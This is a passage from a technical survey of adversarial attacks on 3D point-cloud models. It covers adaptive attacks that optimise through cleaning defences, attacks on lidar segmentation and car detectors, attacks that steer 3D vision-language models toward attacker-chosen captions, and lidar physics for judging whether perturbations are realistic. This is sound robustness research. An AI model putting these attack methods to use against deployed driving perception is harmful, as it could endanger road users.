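Some attacks survive cleaning steps they weren't designed to defeat. In the *APC* experiments, PointNet with outlier removal was only 16.7% accurate under HiT-ADV, which makes smooth dents and bulges that produce few outliers. CFG, computed on PointNet with a perturbation budget of 0.18, succeeded 79.2% of the time against random sampling and 62.9% against outlier removal. Adversarial training, which changes the network instead of the cloud, limited the same attack to a 22.6% success rate.

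An adaptive attack goes further and includes the cleaning in the calculation. An ordinary attack raises the loss on the cloud that the attacker produces,

maximise J(f(P′), y).

If the system applies a cleaning step d first, the classifier never sees P′. The adaptive attacker therefore solves

maximise J(f(d(P′)), y),

with the same limit on the distance between P′ and the original.

Suppose that moving one point outwards by a distance t raises the loss by 10 · t, but the filter deletes the point once t exceeds 0.06. An ordinary attack that moves the point by 0.3 would raise the loss by 3 without the filter, but gains nothing with it. An adaptive attack moves the point by only 0.06 and raises the loss by 0.6. The attacker can make up for this smaller gain per point by moving many points.

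The main difficulty is getting a gradient through d, and the solution depends on the cleaning method. For outlier removal, the attacker can hold the set of surviving points fixed during each small step, as with the neighbourhoods discussed earlier. For random sampling, the attacker averages the loss over many random subsets so that the change works for most of them. PU-Net is a neural network, so the attacker can backpropagate through it directly.

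IF-Defense and diffusion models are harder to differentiate through because they clean the cloud in many steps. An attacker with enough memory can compute the gradient through all of them. An approximation that uses less memory is to run the real cleaning, compute the gradient at its output, and apply that gradient directly to P′. This is reasonable as long as the cleaning moves the points only slightly. An attacker who queries the complete system doesn't need either method, because every output already includes the effect of the cleaning.

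In 2020, Sun and colleagues reached a 100% success rate with adaptive attacks on the defences they tested, which included removing outliers. The reduction from 74.2% to 16.2% that Liu and colleagues measured therefore applies to an attacker who doesn't know about the filter or doesn't plan for it. Liu and colleagues' conclusion that point-cloud networks are easier to defend than image networks is based on such attacks.

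PWAVEP and APC are too recent for Sun and colleagues to have tested them, and the published comparisons don't provide an equivalent test. Li and colleagues assume an attacker with full access to the classifier and the dataset, but their five attacks and their additional test with added points target only the classifier. The results for Ada3Diff come from the same five attacks, so they don't measure how well diffusion-based cleaning resists an attacker who optimises through it.

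PWAVEP scores points by their high-frequency coefficients, so an adaptive attacker might start with smooth changes. It also filters or deletes only the highest-scoring 10% of points, so if a change were spread evenly over the whole object, the defense would leave most of the altered points nearly untouched. Neither approach is certain to work, since the classifier might resist such changes better.

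APC looks easier to include in an attack because it is a small network with an ordinary gradient. The attacker would maximise J(f(P′ + C(P′)), y) and treat the preceding outlier removal as described above. APC learned to correct changes aimed at the classifier alone, so its training did not cover changes aimed at both networks. The eleven attacks in the paper's main experiments give the attacker white-box access only to the classifier.

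Even this may not hold for every row of the comparison. In the same experiments, PointNet with adversarial training scores 85.9% on clean objects and 85.8% under projected gradient descent. In the headline comparison by Sun and colleagues, an adversarially trained PointNet of the usual design kept only 18.5% accuracy under attack, and their DeepSym version kept 47.0%. The limits on the perturbation may have differed, but a loss of 0.1 percentage points would be expected if the attack had been computed on the ordinary PointNet and then reused on the adversarially trained one.

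## Attacks on segmentation, detection and language models

A classifier gives one label to a whole object. For a room or a street, a segmentation network returns thousands of labels and a detector returns a set of boxes, while a language model returns a sentence. The attacker can still shift, add or remove points, but must choose which part of the output to change and use a loss that measures that change.

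### Objectives and scores

In segmentation, every point has its own label. To ruin the whole output, an attacker raises the sum of the losses at all the points. To hide an object, the attacker picks the set T of points that belong to it and a target label t, such as "wall", and minimises

Σ over i in T of max( highest score of any other label at i − score of t at i, 0 ).

This is the term g from the attack by Xiang and colleagues, summed over only the points in T, so the attack does nothing to preserve the labels of other points.

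The share of correctly labelled points is a poor score for segmentation, because large classes dominate it. If a scan has 1,000 points and only 10 of them lie on a cyclist, a network that labels the cyclist as road is still 99% accurate. Researchers therefore use the intersection over union (IoU), which for one class is

IoU = TP / (TP + FP + FN).

TP is the number of points correctly assigned to the class, FP is the number wrongly assigned to it, and FN is the number that belong to the class but received another label. The missed cyclist has an IoU of 0. The mIoU is the mean IoU over all classes.

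A detector returns boxes, each with a class and a confidence. Its loss adds up the errors in class, position and size, and the attacker raises this total. A box counts as correct if its IoU with a real object's box, here computed from volumes, exceeds a threshold. Average precision (AP) combines precision, the share of reported boxes that are correct, with recall, the share of real objects found. Suppose a scene has four cars and the detector reports five boxes, which in order of confidence are right, right, wrong, right and wrong. Precision is 1 when the detector finds the first car, 1 at the second and 3/4 at the third, and the fourth car counts as 0 because the detector never finds it. The average, 0.69, is the AP for cars, and the mean AP over all classes is the mAP.

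mAP can be low even when no objects have vanished from the output, because a detected box counts as correct only if its overlap with the true box, measured as intersection over union (IoU), reaches a threshold. The usual threshold for cars in KITTI is 0.7, and a 4-metre-long box that is otherwise correct fails it if it is about 0.7 metres too far forward. Attack studies often report the mAP ratio, which is the mAP under attack as a percentage of the mAP on unaltered scans.

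A language model produces its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns each token a probability. The attacker adds up the logarithms of the probabilities of the tokens in a chosen sentence, then raises the sum to force the model to produce that sentence or lowers it to prevent the model from doing so.

### Colour and position indoors

In *On Adversarial Robustness of Point Cloud Semantic Segmentation*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2021) attacked rooms from S3DIS, a collection of indoor scans with 13 classes. Each cloud has 4,096 coloured points, so an attacker can recolour a point without moving it. They used projected gradient descent with a fixed limit on the change, and a Carlini-Wagner-style search with no fixed limit. The table gives average results for ResGCN-28, which links neighbouring points, as DGCNN does. Without an attack, ResGCN-28 labels 85.9% of points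 correctly.

| What the attacker changes | Accuracy, fixed limit | Points changed | Accuracy, no fixed limit | Points changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 12.1% | 1,130 | 9.0% | 1,635 |
| Coordinates | 16.5% | 2,994 | 27.6% | 4,065 |
| Both | 31.1% | 2,407 | 12.6% | 2,519 |

Xu and colleagues conclude that colour is a more vulnerable feature than coordinates. Recolouring a point leaves its position unchanged, but they explain that moving it changes which points count as its neighbours, which makes the outcome hard to control. After their coordinate attack, more than 88% of the neighbours were different.

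The last row suggests that the searches were far from optimal. An attacker who can change both features can always leave the coordinates alone, so the best attack on both must be at least as strong as the best attack on colour. Yet both searches did worse when changing both features than when changing colour alone. Colour attacks may therefore be stronger partly because colour is easier to optimise.

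Ciprián-Sánchez, Burmeister and colleagues (2025) later found the same difference with another method in *Explaining 3D Point Cloud Semantic Segmentation Models Through Adversarial Attacks*. They needed considerably larger changes to positions than to colours to fool most of the networks they tested. The networks were most sensitive to the green channel and least sensitive to the red.

Xu and colleagues attacked three networks by changing the colours of the points, with no fixed limit on the size of the changes. As a control, they added random colour noise of the same average size.

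| Network | No attack | Random noise | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet++ | 82.7% | 77.3% | 7.9% |
| ResGCN-28 | 85.9% | 82.4% | 6.8% |
| RandLA-Net | about 84% | 78.0% | 7.5% |

The three networks end with similar accuracies because the attack stops once accuracy falls below 7.7%, the level of random guessing among 13 classes. These accuracies therefore do not support the paper's description of the networks as similarly vulnerable. The size of the change is more informative. ResGCN-28 reached this level with an average distance of 4.3, while PointNet++ required 18.3 on clouds with the same number of points. RandLA-Net takes ten times as many points, so its distance of 17.1 is not comparable.

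Boards and doors were easier to hide than chairs. When the target label was "wall", the search without a limit relabelled at least 93% of the points on boards and doors in all three networks. For chairs it relabelled 18% in PointNet++, 52% in ResGCN-28 and 86% in RandLA-Net. Xu and colleagues suspect that complex shapes are harder to relabel. A simpler reason may be that colour is one of the few things that distinguish a flat board from the wall it hangs on, while a chair can still be recognised by its shape after its colours change.

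### The labels of unaltered points

Changing some points can alter the labels predicted for others. Xu and colleagues measured this in the hiding experiments by separately scoring the points outside the attacked object. They compared this score with the accuracy on the whole scene, apparently from before the attack, so the difference is only an estimate of the damage.

When the search had no fixed limit, PointNet++'s accuracy on the unaltered points was 3 to 24 percentage points lower than this baseline, depending on the object. The gap was at most 10 percentage points for ResGCN-28 and less than one percentage point for RandLA-Net.

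The attack with a fixed limit was worse at hiding objects and lowered accuracy more on the rest of the scene. When used to make ResGCN-28 label chairs as wall, it succeeded on only 0.9% of their points. Accuracy on the rest of the scene was 62.0%, compared with a baseline of 93.0%. The changes spread because ResGCN-28 computes each point's features from its neighbours, and the loss covers only the chair's points.

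An attacker can also use this spread deliberately. Ciprián-Sánchez and colleagues compute the loss over all the points of a target class but, according to the paper's supplement, change only the critical ones. Recolouring very few points was often enough. However, they count an attack as successful if it lowers the probability of the correct class across the target's points, which is a weaker result than a wrong label at each one.

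The colour attack also worked on outdoor scenes. On Semantic3D, a set of very large laser scans with colour, Xu and colleagues reduced RandLA-Net's accuracy from 98.3% to 16.0% and its mIoU from 63.3% to 7.7%. They could also make the network label about 95% of the points on cars as vegetation.

### Driving scenes as range images

Lidar scans of streets usually have no colour, and many segmentation networks process them as range images. In *LiDAR-SHIELD*, Gkillas, Kapsali and colleagues (2026) attacked three such networks. They present a testing toolkit that keeps each network in its own software environment and sends it requests for basic information, a prediction or a gradient. The same attack code can therefore test networks that need incompatible software.

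For segmentation, the toolkit alters the values in the range image directly. The budgets below are in the units of the network's input, so they do not convert directly to centimetres. The table shows the mIoU of LENet, a small range-image network, on SemanticKITTI after 40 steps of projected gradient descent. LENet's mIoU without an attack is 64.7%.

| Type of limit | Small budget | Medium budget | Large budget |
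|---|---|---|---|
| L2 norm of the whole change (3, 6, 9) | 50.1% | 46.9% | 41.7% |
| Change to any one value (0.1, 0.3, 0.5) | 43.9% | 38.3% | 34.7% |

The other two networks, CENet and FIDNet, lost about as much as LENet. With an L2 budget of 6, each of the three lost 17 or 18 percentage points.

In tests by Gkillas and colleagues, a black-box attack lowered LENet's mIoU more than a white-box attack did, which contradicts their claim that white-box attacks establish an upper bound on the risk. The black-box method, Square Attack, changes random square patches of the input and keeps a change if it increases the loss. With 1,000 queries and a budget of 0.3 per value, it lowered mIoU to 19.5%. The white-box attack lowered it to 38.3% with the same budget and to 34.7% with a budget of 0.5.

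An attacker with the gradients can ignore them and run Square Attack, so full access can't make the best possible attack weaker. The white-box search failed to find changes as harmful as those Square Attack found. The damage measured in any attack is only a lower bound on the damage possible.

The step size may be part of the problem. Each of the 40 steps was one fortieth of the budget, so a value could reach its limit only if every step went in the same direction. With a budget of 0.3, each step is 0.0075. If the gradient points up 30 times and down 10 times, the value moves a total of only 0.15, half the budget. Larger steps, several random starts or a loss that ignores points with wrong labels might all work better.

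### Detecting cars, pedestrians and cyclists

For detection, LiDAR-SHIELD changes the points themselves. Gkillas and colleagues tested two detectors on KITTI: SECOND, which uses voxels, and PointPillars, which uses pillars. The white-box attacks adapt methods from object classification:

- The shifting attack uses projected gradient descent, with a limit on the straight-line distance each point can move.
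- The removing attack repeatedly deletes the points with the largest gradients.
- The adding attack places 300 new points where the gradients are largest, then moves them to raise the loss.

The table gives the mAP ratios.

| Attack | SECOND | PointPillars |
|---|---|---|
| Shifts up to 5 cm | 90.9% | 33.0% |
| Shifts up to 7 cm | 83.1% | 19.6% |
| Shifts up to 10 cm | 65.5% | 10.6% |
| 0.5% of points removed | 83.2% | 80.3% |
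| 1.5% of points removed | 68.0% | 57.4% |
| 300 points added, moved up to 0.3 m | 71.7% | 87.9% |
| 300 points added, moved up to 0.5 m | 65.3% | 75.8% |
| 300 points added, moved up to 0.7 m | 71.1% | 76.8% |

Removing 1.5% of the points does so much damage because most of a street scan is road, walls and vegetation, and an attacker can concentrate the deletions on the few objects that count toward the score.

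The adding attack has the same weakness as the white-box attack on LENet. Raising the limit from 0.5 to 0.7 metres made it less effective on both detectors. Gkillas and colleagues suggest that the higher limit lets the added points move away from the most influential regions. But it doesn't force any point to move farther, so a better search could have done at least as much damage as with the 0.5-metre limit.

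The toolkit's black-box attack on detectors is LiDAttack, which adds 20 points within half a metre of the target object's box. It uses a genetic algorithm, which keeps a set of candidate arrangements, combines the ones that harm the detector most and makes random changes to the results. It also uses simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts a worse arrangement early in the search to avoid getting stuck. With at most 1,000 queries per target, LiDAttack lowered SECOND's mAP from 70.4% to 52.5%, about 75% of its original value. The white-box adding attack did more damage, but LiDAttack needs no gradients.

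Gkillas and colleagues also tested the detectors on 3,000 frames from CARLA, a driving simulator. After shifts of up to 10 cm, PointPillars retained 3.5% of its original mAP and SECOND retained 73.2%.

### Why pillars suffer more than voxels

*A Comprehensive Study of the Robustness for LiDAR-based 3D Object Detectors* (Zhang, Hou and Yuan, 2022), an earlier study, tested eight detectors with the same three kinds of change. It reached similar figures on KITTI and looked into the causes. Its limits differ slightly from those in LiDAR-SHIELD, and the table lists both.

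| Attack | SECOND, Gkillas | SECOND, Zhang | PointPillars, Gkillas | PointPillars, Zhang |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shifts up to 10 cm | 65.5% | 70.8% | 10.6% | 7.3% |
| 1.5% (Gkillas) or 2% (Zhang) removed | 68.0% | 67.9% | 57.4% | 65.1% |
| 300 (Gkillas) or 164 (Zhang) added, moved up to 0.3 m | 71.7% | 85.5% | 87.9% | 89.8% |

The detectors differ greatly only when points are shifted. Removing points affects them about equally in the study by Zhang and colleagues, and adding points harms SECOND more than PointPillars in both studies.

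The size of the pillars does not seem to be what makes PointPillars vulnerable, although they are much larger than voxels. When Zhang and colleagues varied their width between 8 and 20 cm, the network never kept more than about 8% of its mAP under 10 cm shifts. How the network describes each point mattered far more. Besides a point's coordinates and reflected intensity, PointPillars records the point's offsets from the average position of the points in the pillar and from the pillar's centre. Zhang and colleagues retrained the network without some of these values.

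| What PointPillars records | mAP ratio, shifts up to 5 cm | mAP ratio, shifts up to 10 cm |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinates and intensity only | 83.8% | 64.3% |
| Also offset from the average | 49.7% | 25.2% |
| Also offset from the centre | 36.5% | 11.6% |
| Both offsets | 32.9% | 7.3% |

The size of the shift relative to each measurement probably explains this. A 10 cm shift changes the distance to a car 50 metres away by 0.2%. In a pillar 16 cm wide, a point's horizontal offset from the centre is at most 8 cm in each direction, so the same shift can change the offset by more than its normal maximum.

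SECOND instead represents each voxel by the average of the points inside it. If one of ten points in a voxel moves 5 cm without leaving it, the average moves only 0.5 cm. The averaging also gives all ten points the same gradient, so the attack pushes them in the same direction.

But SECOND appears robust partly because the attack fails. Its voxels measure 5 × 5 × 10 cm, so a shift of 10 cm often moves a point into another voxel, and the gradient does not account for this. In one test, Zhang and colleagues attacked SECOND with shifts of up to 7 cm and then sorted the points into voxels again. The mAP rose to 103% of its original value. Reversing the direction of every step made the attack effective, and the 70.8% in the table comes from this reversed version. The gradient is therefore a poor guide to which shifts do the most harm, and the result is weak evidence of how SECOND would perform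 in the worst case.

Shifts computed on other networks confirm this. The next table gives the mAP ratios for shifts of up to 10 cm.

| Network used to compute the shifts | SECOND | PointPillars |
|---|---|---|
| The detector itself | 70.8% | 7.3% |
| PointRCNN, a detector that reads points directly | 49.8% | 81.3% |
| PointNet++, trained for segmentation | 48.1% | 80.2% |

PointPillars is far easier to fool than SECOND when the attacker has the detector itself, but harder when the attacker has to use a substitute. PointPillars may resist point shifts computed on other networks because it encodes points so differently from them.

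Direct removal has a similar flaw. Zhang and colleagues' attack ranks points by the size of their gradients, which is an unreliable guide to which points to delete. Deletions computed on PDV, a voxel detector that uses the number of points in a box to judge how reliable the box is, left SECOND with 47.9% of its mAP and PointPillars with 49.4%. Deletions computed on SECOND and PointPillars themselves did less damage, leaving 67.9% and 65.1%.

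Cleaning a scan before detection protects the detector only when the attacker doesn't account for the cleaning. For example, rotating each scan by 22.5° before detection raised PointPillars' mAP ratio under an attack that shifts points from 7.3% to 59.5%. When the attacker computed the shifts on the rotated scan, the ratio was only 7.7%.

After adversarial training on shifted scans, SECOND had a higher mAP under attack (85.0%) than on unaltered scans (65.6%). This seems too good, since an attack should not improve detection. One possible cause is that the attacker uses the true boxes to compute the shifts, so the shifted points may contain clues about where those boxes are, which a network could learn to use during training.

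### Models that answer in sentences

A 3D language model combines a point-cloud encoder with a large language model, so users can ask about an object and get a written answer. The encoder condenses the cloud into feature vectors, which a connecting network converts into a form the language model can process alongside words. Liu and Cheung (2026), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of 3D Large Vision-Language Models*, attacked two such models, PointLLM and GPT4Point, which both take 8,192 coloured points as input.

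The two white-box attacks correspond to the two stages of training these models. In the first stage, the model learns to match the features of a shape with words, so the vision attack targets the converted features f(P). It compares features by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The untargeted version lowers the similarity between f(P′) and f(P), and the targeted version raises the similarity between f(P′) and the features of another object.

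In the second stage, the model learns to follow instructions and produce full answers. The caption attack targets these answers by lowering the probability of the correct description or raising the probability of one the attacker chooses. Both attacks make neighbouring points move together, using smoothing borrowed from HiT-ADV, the attack in *Hide in Thicket* (2024).

Because the models produce free-form text, Liu and Cheung used GPT-4 to judge whether an answer named the right category. For each object, the attack ran ten rounds of 100 steps, allowing less distortion after a success and more after a failure. The table shows the success rates on ModelNet40 for only those objects that the model had named correctly before the attack.

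| Attack | PointLLM, untargeted | PointLLM, targeted | GPT4Point, untargeted | GPT4Point, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision | 85.4% | 14.1% | 92.9% | 17.9% |
| Caption | 82.6% | 12.1% | 91.7% | 17.1% |

The targeted attacks also distorted the objects more. In the vision attack on PointLLM, the Hausdorff distance averaged 0.06 for untargeted changes and 0.22 for targeted ones.

Targeted attacks look stronger when the model has to write a full description. GPT-4 scored each description from 0 to 100 by how many attributes it shared with a reference. Without an attack, GPT4Point's descriptions scored 48.4 against the correct description and 4.2 against the one the attacker wanted. The caption attack raised the second score to 27.7, more than half the model's normal score against the correct description. PointLLM was harder to steer, reaching only 9.6 against the attacker's description.

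Simple cleaning made little difference to the untargeted attacks. Outlier removal lowered the success rate of the vision attack on PointLLM from 85.4% to 84.9%, and DUP-Net lowered it to 80.5%. Liu and Cheung do not report how often the models name unaltered objects correctly after cleaning, so the cleaning itself may have caused some of the errors counted as successful attacks.

### An obstructive encoder or a weak search

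Liu and Cheung attribute the low success rate of targeted attacks to the 3D encoder. They argue that its features change so irregularly as points move that an attacker can hardly steer them towards a chosen meaning. To test this, they removed every limit on distortion and ran the targeted caption attack both by moving the points and by changing the encoder's output directly.

| What the attacker changes | PointLLM, ModelNet40 | PointLLM, Objaverse | GPT4Point, ModelNet40 | GPT4Point, Objaverse |
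|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points | 16.0% | 20.4% | 20.2% | 23.9% |
| Encoder output | 48.9% | 76.9% | 67.6% | 84.5% |

Objaverse is a more varied collection of 3D objects. On both datasets, bypassing the encoder made the attack about three to four times as successful. This supports part of the claim, because the search is evidently harder when it has to go through the encoder. But the comparison favours direct changes to the features, because an attacker who sets them freely can use combinations that no point cloud would produce.

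The results for moving points are hard to explain by the encoder alone. Without a distortion limit, the attacker could move every point of a chair onto a point of a bathtub. The model would then receive an ordinary bathtub, and the attack would succeed if the model recognised it. A successful attack therefore exists for every target object that the model recognises, and the irregular features can only make it hard to find by following the gradient from the chair.

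Other results suggest that the search was weak. In a separate test, Liu and Cheung kept the limits on how far points could move but dropped the smoothing. The caption attack on PointLLM then succeeded on 15.6% of ModelNet40 objects, almost the same as the 16.0% without any restrictions. If the size of the change had been the main obstacle, removing the limits should have helped much more. Smoothing had a larger effect, cutting the rate to 8.2%, because it prevents points from following their own gradients. Even when the attacker could set the encoder's output freely, more than half of the attempts on PointLLM failed on ModelNet40, and the encoder can't be responsible for those failures.

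Liu and Cheung contrast their results with earlier work on image-language models, where targeted attacks are often highly effective. They did not run the same search on such a model, so the contrast does not separate the effect of 3D input from that of the search. A more direct test would start from the target object's own points and gradually move them towards the original object while the model still gives the attacker's answer.

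## What a lidar scan can contain

The attacks described so far edit coordinates directly, and only a distance limit restricts where a point may go. But a lidar measures distances along a fixed set of directions, and software then computes the coordinates. Many altered clouds therefore contain points that the sensor could not have recorded in any scene.

### From a pulse to a point

KITTI's scans come from an HDL-64, a lidar by the Californian company Velodyne that turns ten times a second, as *Semantic Scene Completion using Local Deep Implicit Functions on LiDAR Data* (2020) notes. According to Velodyne's *HDL-64E S2 and S2.1 High Definition LiDAR Sensor User's Manual*, it carries 64 lasers, each at its own fixed vertical angle. At ten turns per second, every laser fires 2,083 times per turn, or once every 0.1728°. The sensor measures the time t until the reflection of a pulse arrives, which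 gives the distance

r = c · t / 2,

where c is the speed of light. The division by 2 is there because the light travels out and back. A reflection from a car 40 metres away takes about 267 billionths of a second. The sensor stores the distance in steps of 0.2 cm, along with the strength of the reflection, or intensity, as a number from 0 to 255.

Two angles describe the beam's direction: the azimuth α, measured around the vertical axis, and the elevation ω, measured up or down from the horizontal. Seen from the side, the beam is the longest side of a right-angled triangle with height r · sin ω and base r · cos ω. Seen from above, the azimuth splits this base between the x and y axes. The point is therefore at

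x = r · cos ω · cos α,
y = r · cos ω · sin α,
z = r · sin ω.

Velodyne measures azimuth from the y axis, which swaps the sine and cosine of α. For the Waymo Open Dataset, a large collection of driving scenes, Sun, Kretzschmar and colleagues (2019), in *Scalability in Perception for Autonomous Driving*, give the reverse formulas:

r = √(x² + y² + z²), α = atan2(y, x), ω = atan2(z, √(x² + y²)).

The function atan2 is an arctangent that gives the angle in the correct quadrant. These formulas show which beam any point in a stored cloud would have to belong to.

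The result needs a small correction, because the lasers are not all exactly at the origin. If a laser is 3 cm to one side, the computed angle is off by 0.17° at 10 metres, a whole azimuth step, but only by 0.04° at 40 metres. The manufacturer supplies a calibration file that lists each laser's offset.

The raw data format of some sensors restricts where points can be. Velodyne's *VLP-32C User Manual* describes a lidar with 32 lasers whose data packets contain no elevations. Software infers the elevation from a measurement's position in the packet. Each block of data holds one azimuth and 32 pairs of distance and reflectivity, so someone editing the packets could change any distance but could not change a point's elevation or add a 33rd point to a block. An attacker can do either only after software converts the measurements to x, y and z coordinates.

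### The limits on a raw scan

A raw scan amounts to a range image with one row per laser and one column per azimuth step. For the HDL-64, the image is about 64 × 2,083. *CrossLiDAR* (2026) gives 64 × 2,650 for Waymo's roof lidar and 200 × 600 for each of its four side lidars.

In such a table, an attacker who shifts a point can change only its distance. If r changes by Δr, the point moves by

Δr · (cos ω · cos α, cos ω · sin α, sin ω),

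straight towards the sensor or away from it. The attacker chooses one number per point instead of three.

An added point has to lie on one of the lidar's laser rays, and it replaces any point that ray had already recorded. For lidars that keep only the strongest reflection, *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion Model in Autonomous Driving* (2023) and *Navigating Threats* (2024) allow at most one point per ray, at one of the sensor's vertical angles. An attacker could also add a point on a ray that recorded nothing, but there are few of these. In KITTI scans, about nine-tenths of the rays record a point (120,000 points on average), and many of the rest presumably face the sky.

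Gkillas and colleagues' attacks on detectors follow neither rule, since they can move points in any direction and simply append new points to the scan.

A solid surface also hides everything behind it. Each point shows where a surface is and that the line from the sensor to that surface was clear. Hu, Ziglar and colleagues (2019) found in *What You See is What You Get* that a common way of giving detectors more training examples of rare objects ignores this. Researchers copy a bus or a trailer from one scan into another, and sometimes it ends up behind a wall. Hu and colleagues tried deleting either the inserted points that the wall would hide or the part of the wall that stands in the way.

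*SHIFT3D* (2023) inserts objects into a scan without changing the number of points. For each beam near a new object, it checks whether the beam would hit the object before reaching its recorded point. If so, it moves the point to the object's surface.

If a surface is removed, the beam continues and records the next surface behind it. If nothing reflects enough light, the cell stays empty and the VLP-32C reports a distance of 0, as it does for a pulse fired into the sky. Zhang and colleagues list other causes of missing points, including poorly reflecting surfaces, fog, heavy rain, and dust or insects on the sensor. A few empty cells on a car are therefore normal. Deleting all of a car's points and leaving the cells empty is different from removing the car, because without the car those beams would mostly hit the road or whatever stood behind it.

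These rules restrict the directions of points much more than their distances. The HDL-64 can measure from about 0.9 to 120 metres, and almost any combination of distances in that range could come from some scene, even if that scene needs a small plate hanging in the path of every beam. Checking a cloud against the rules can show that it is not a raw scan, but not that anyone could build the scene it would require.

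### The back of a car at 40 metres

Suppose the back of a car is 1.8 metres wide and 1.5 metres high, and faces the lidar squarely. At 40 metres, an azimuth step of 0.1728° puts neighbouring beams 12 cm apart, so about 15 columns hit the car. The datasheet for a later model, Velodyne's *HDL-64E S3*, gives a vertical spacing of 0.4°, or 28 cm at this distance, so about five rows would fit. That makes about 75 points.

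According to the manual for the earlier model, the upper 32 lasers are 1/3° apart and the lower 32 are 1/2° apart, so 0.4° is roughly an average. Seen from a car roof, another car 40 metres away lies within about 3° of the horizontal, where the upper lasers point, so it would get about 95 points. The next table uses the 1/3° spacing and shows what a 5 cm sideways shift amounts to.

| Distance to the car | 10 m | 20 m | 40 m | 80 m |
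|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sideways gap between beams | 3.0 cm | 6.0 cm | 12.1 cm | 24.1 cm |
| Vertical gap between beams | 5.8 cm | 11.6 cm | 23.3 cm | 46.5 cm |
| Points on the back of the car | 1,540 | 385 | 96 | 24 |
| Angle of a 5 cm sideways shift | 0.29° | 0.14° | 0.07° | 0.04° |
| The same shift in azimuth steps | 1.7 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

At 40 metres, the shifted point has moved less than half the gap between neighbouring beams, so it matches no beam. At 10 metres, it lies between the first and second neighbouring beams. Even a shift that landed exactly on the second beam would not by itself produce a valid scan, because that beam already has a point.

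Elevation is a more reliable check than azimuth, because changes in the sensor's rotation speed don't raise or lower its beams. The VLP-32C keeps its speed only to within 3 turns per minute of the chosen setting, so its columns fall at slightly different azimuths on every turn. A whole scan rotated by 0.07° would therefore look just as ordinary, but a single point 0.07° out of line with its neighbours should still stand out.

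A 5 cm shift in range is much harder to rule out. The HDL-64E manual gives a standard deviation of less than 2 cm for distance. If the errors were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2 cm, about one point in 80 would be off by more than 5 cm, which is roughly one point on the back of this car. The S3 datasheet gives a typical accuracy of ±2 cm for at least 80% of the lasers and 5 cm or better for the rest.

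Rife and Li (2026), in *Characterizing Lidar Range-Measurement Ambiguity due to Multiple Returns*, measured similar errors with two other lidars by repeatedly recording the same beam from a nearly fixed position. The standard deviation was 2 cm on a wall, 1.3 cm on a dense hedge and 0.8 cm on a reflective sign. A single point shifted 5 cm along its beam would therefore be hard to notice, but if every point on the car moved 5 cm in or out, the surface would look clearly rougher than the sensor's noise can explain.

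Zhang and colleagues argue that their shifting attack is plausible because real lidars have errors in both distance and angle. This supports small changes in range better than free movement in three dimensions. If a laser sits at a slightly wrong angle, all its points shift together, whereas the attack moves each point in a separate direction.

The number of points also depends on the sensor. A Velodyne brochure (2022) lists models with 16 to 128 lasers and vertical spacings from 2.0° down to 0.11°. With an azimuth step of 0.2°, the same car at 40 metres would get about 13 points from the coarsest model and up to about 250 from the finest. Partly hidden vehicles get fewer. In the parts of the *MR-LiDAR* (2026) recordings where vehicles were most hidden, lidars with 16 or 32 beams kept between a few points and a few dozen, while those with 80 or 128 beams sometimes kept hundreds.

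A low number of points is therefore suspicious only if the scene doesn't explain it. *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2020) gives two reasons a real vehicle may have few points: it is far away, or something hides it. An HDL-64 scan with a car 10 metres ahead, nothing in front of it and only 60 points on its back could obey the rule for each individual beam, but the other 1,500 or so beams that should have hit the car would have passed through it.

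### Why no scan looks like a CAD model

ModelNet40 clouds have points on every side of an object. If a car were a box 4.5 metres long, 1.8 wide and 1.5 high, and 1,024 points covered it evenly, about 79 would be on the back, which happens to be close to the number the lidar records at 40 metres. The other 945 would be on the front, sides, roof and underside, where a lidar directly behind the car records almost nothing.

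More scanning from the same position would not fill in the missing sides, because the back of the car blocks the beams from reaching the front. Hu and colleagues call a lidar scan "2.5D" because it records one depth per direction, while points sampled from a mesh are fully three-dimensional.

The usual preparation of CAD clouds also discards the information needed for a beam check. Researchers centre each object and scale it to fit a ball of radius 1, and the resulting file gives no sensor position, so it can't show how much of a 0.05 shift lies along a beam. To check whether a real lidar could have recorded the shift, a researcher first has to choose a sensor, a distance and a viewpoint, trace the beams to the object and discard the hidden surfaces.

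### When one beam gives two points

A laser beam widens as it travels. A Clearpath Robotics datasheet for a spinning lidar lists a beam that is 19 mm wide at the sensor and spreads by 0.09°, so it is about 8 cm wide at 40 metres. A single pulse can therefore hit both the edge of a car and the wall behind it. The VLP-32C lidar can report the strongest reflection, the last one or both, but it can report both only if the two surfaces are at least 1 metre apart. The Waymo dataset contains the first two reflections of every pulse, with the first reflections in one range image and the second in another.

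Each beam can then produce at most two points instead of one. Both points must still lie on that beam, and on a VLP-32C they cannot be 30 cm apart.

Near surfaces hide far ones less reliably at edges, in foliage and at windows, even when the lidar keeps only one return. Rife and Li recorded 30 successive measurements along a beam aimed at a window. Three came from the glass, about 11.2 metres away, and the rest appear to have come from the room behind it. Beams through trees in a car park gave distances that differed by up to 2 metres from one rotation of the lidar to the next, and some pulses produced no return. A one-metre jump is therefore normal for a point in a treetop but not for one on a flat wall.

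Intensity can help with unclear cases. Sun, Kretzschmar and colleagues found that a weak reflection with an unusually stretched pulse is a strong sign of dust, fog or rain. An attacker who changes only a point's coordinates leaves its old intensity, which may not match the new distance or surface. But intensity varies so much with material and angle that it can rarely prove tampering.

### Correction for the vehicle's motion

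A lidar that turns ten times per second takes a tenth of a second to complete one turn. A car driving at 20 metres per second moves 2 metres in that time, so the lidar measures the first and last points of the scan from different positions. Software usually corrects for this by moving each point to where it would have been if the lidar had measured everything at one instant. *UrbanIng-V2X* (2025), a dataset recorded by several vehicles and roadside sensors, makes this correction separately for every point.

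The corrected points no longer lie on one regular set of beams from a single origin. In *Scan-based Semantic Segmentation of LiDAR Point Clouds*, Triess, Peter and colleagues (2020) put corrected KITTI scans back into a grid, and some points fell into the same cell while other cells stayed empty. A strict beam check would therefore reject many genuine points.

With enough information, a checker can undo the correction. Waymo stores the vehicle's position and orientation for every cell of the range image, so a checker can still run the full beam check. *ParisLuco3D* (2023) gives the time and laser number of every point in both its raw and corrected scans, and notes that other datasets often lack them. KITTI also publishes uncorrected scans, but only as lists of coordinates. These lists run through one laser after another, so Triess and colleagues recovered the rows by starting a new one wherever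 the azimuth jumped by more than 0.3°.

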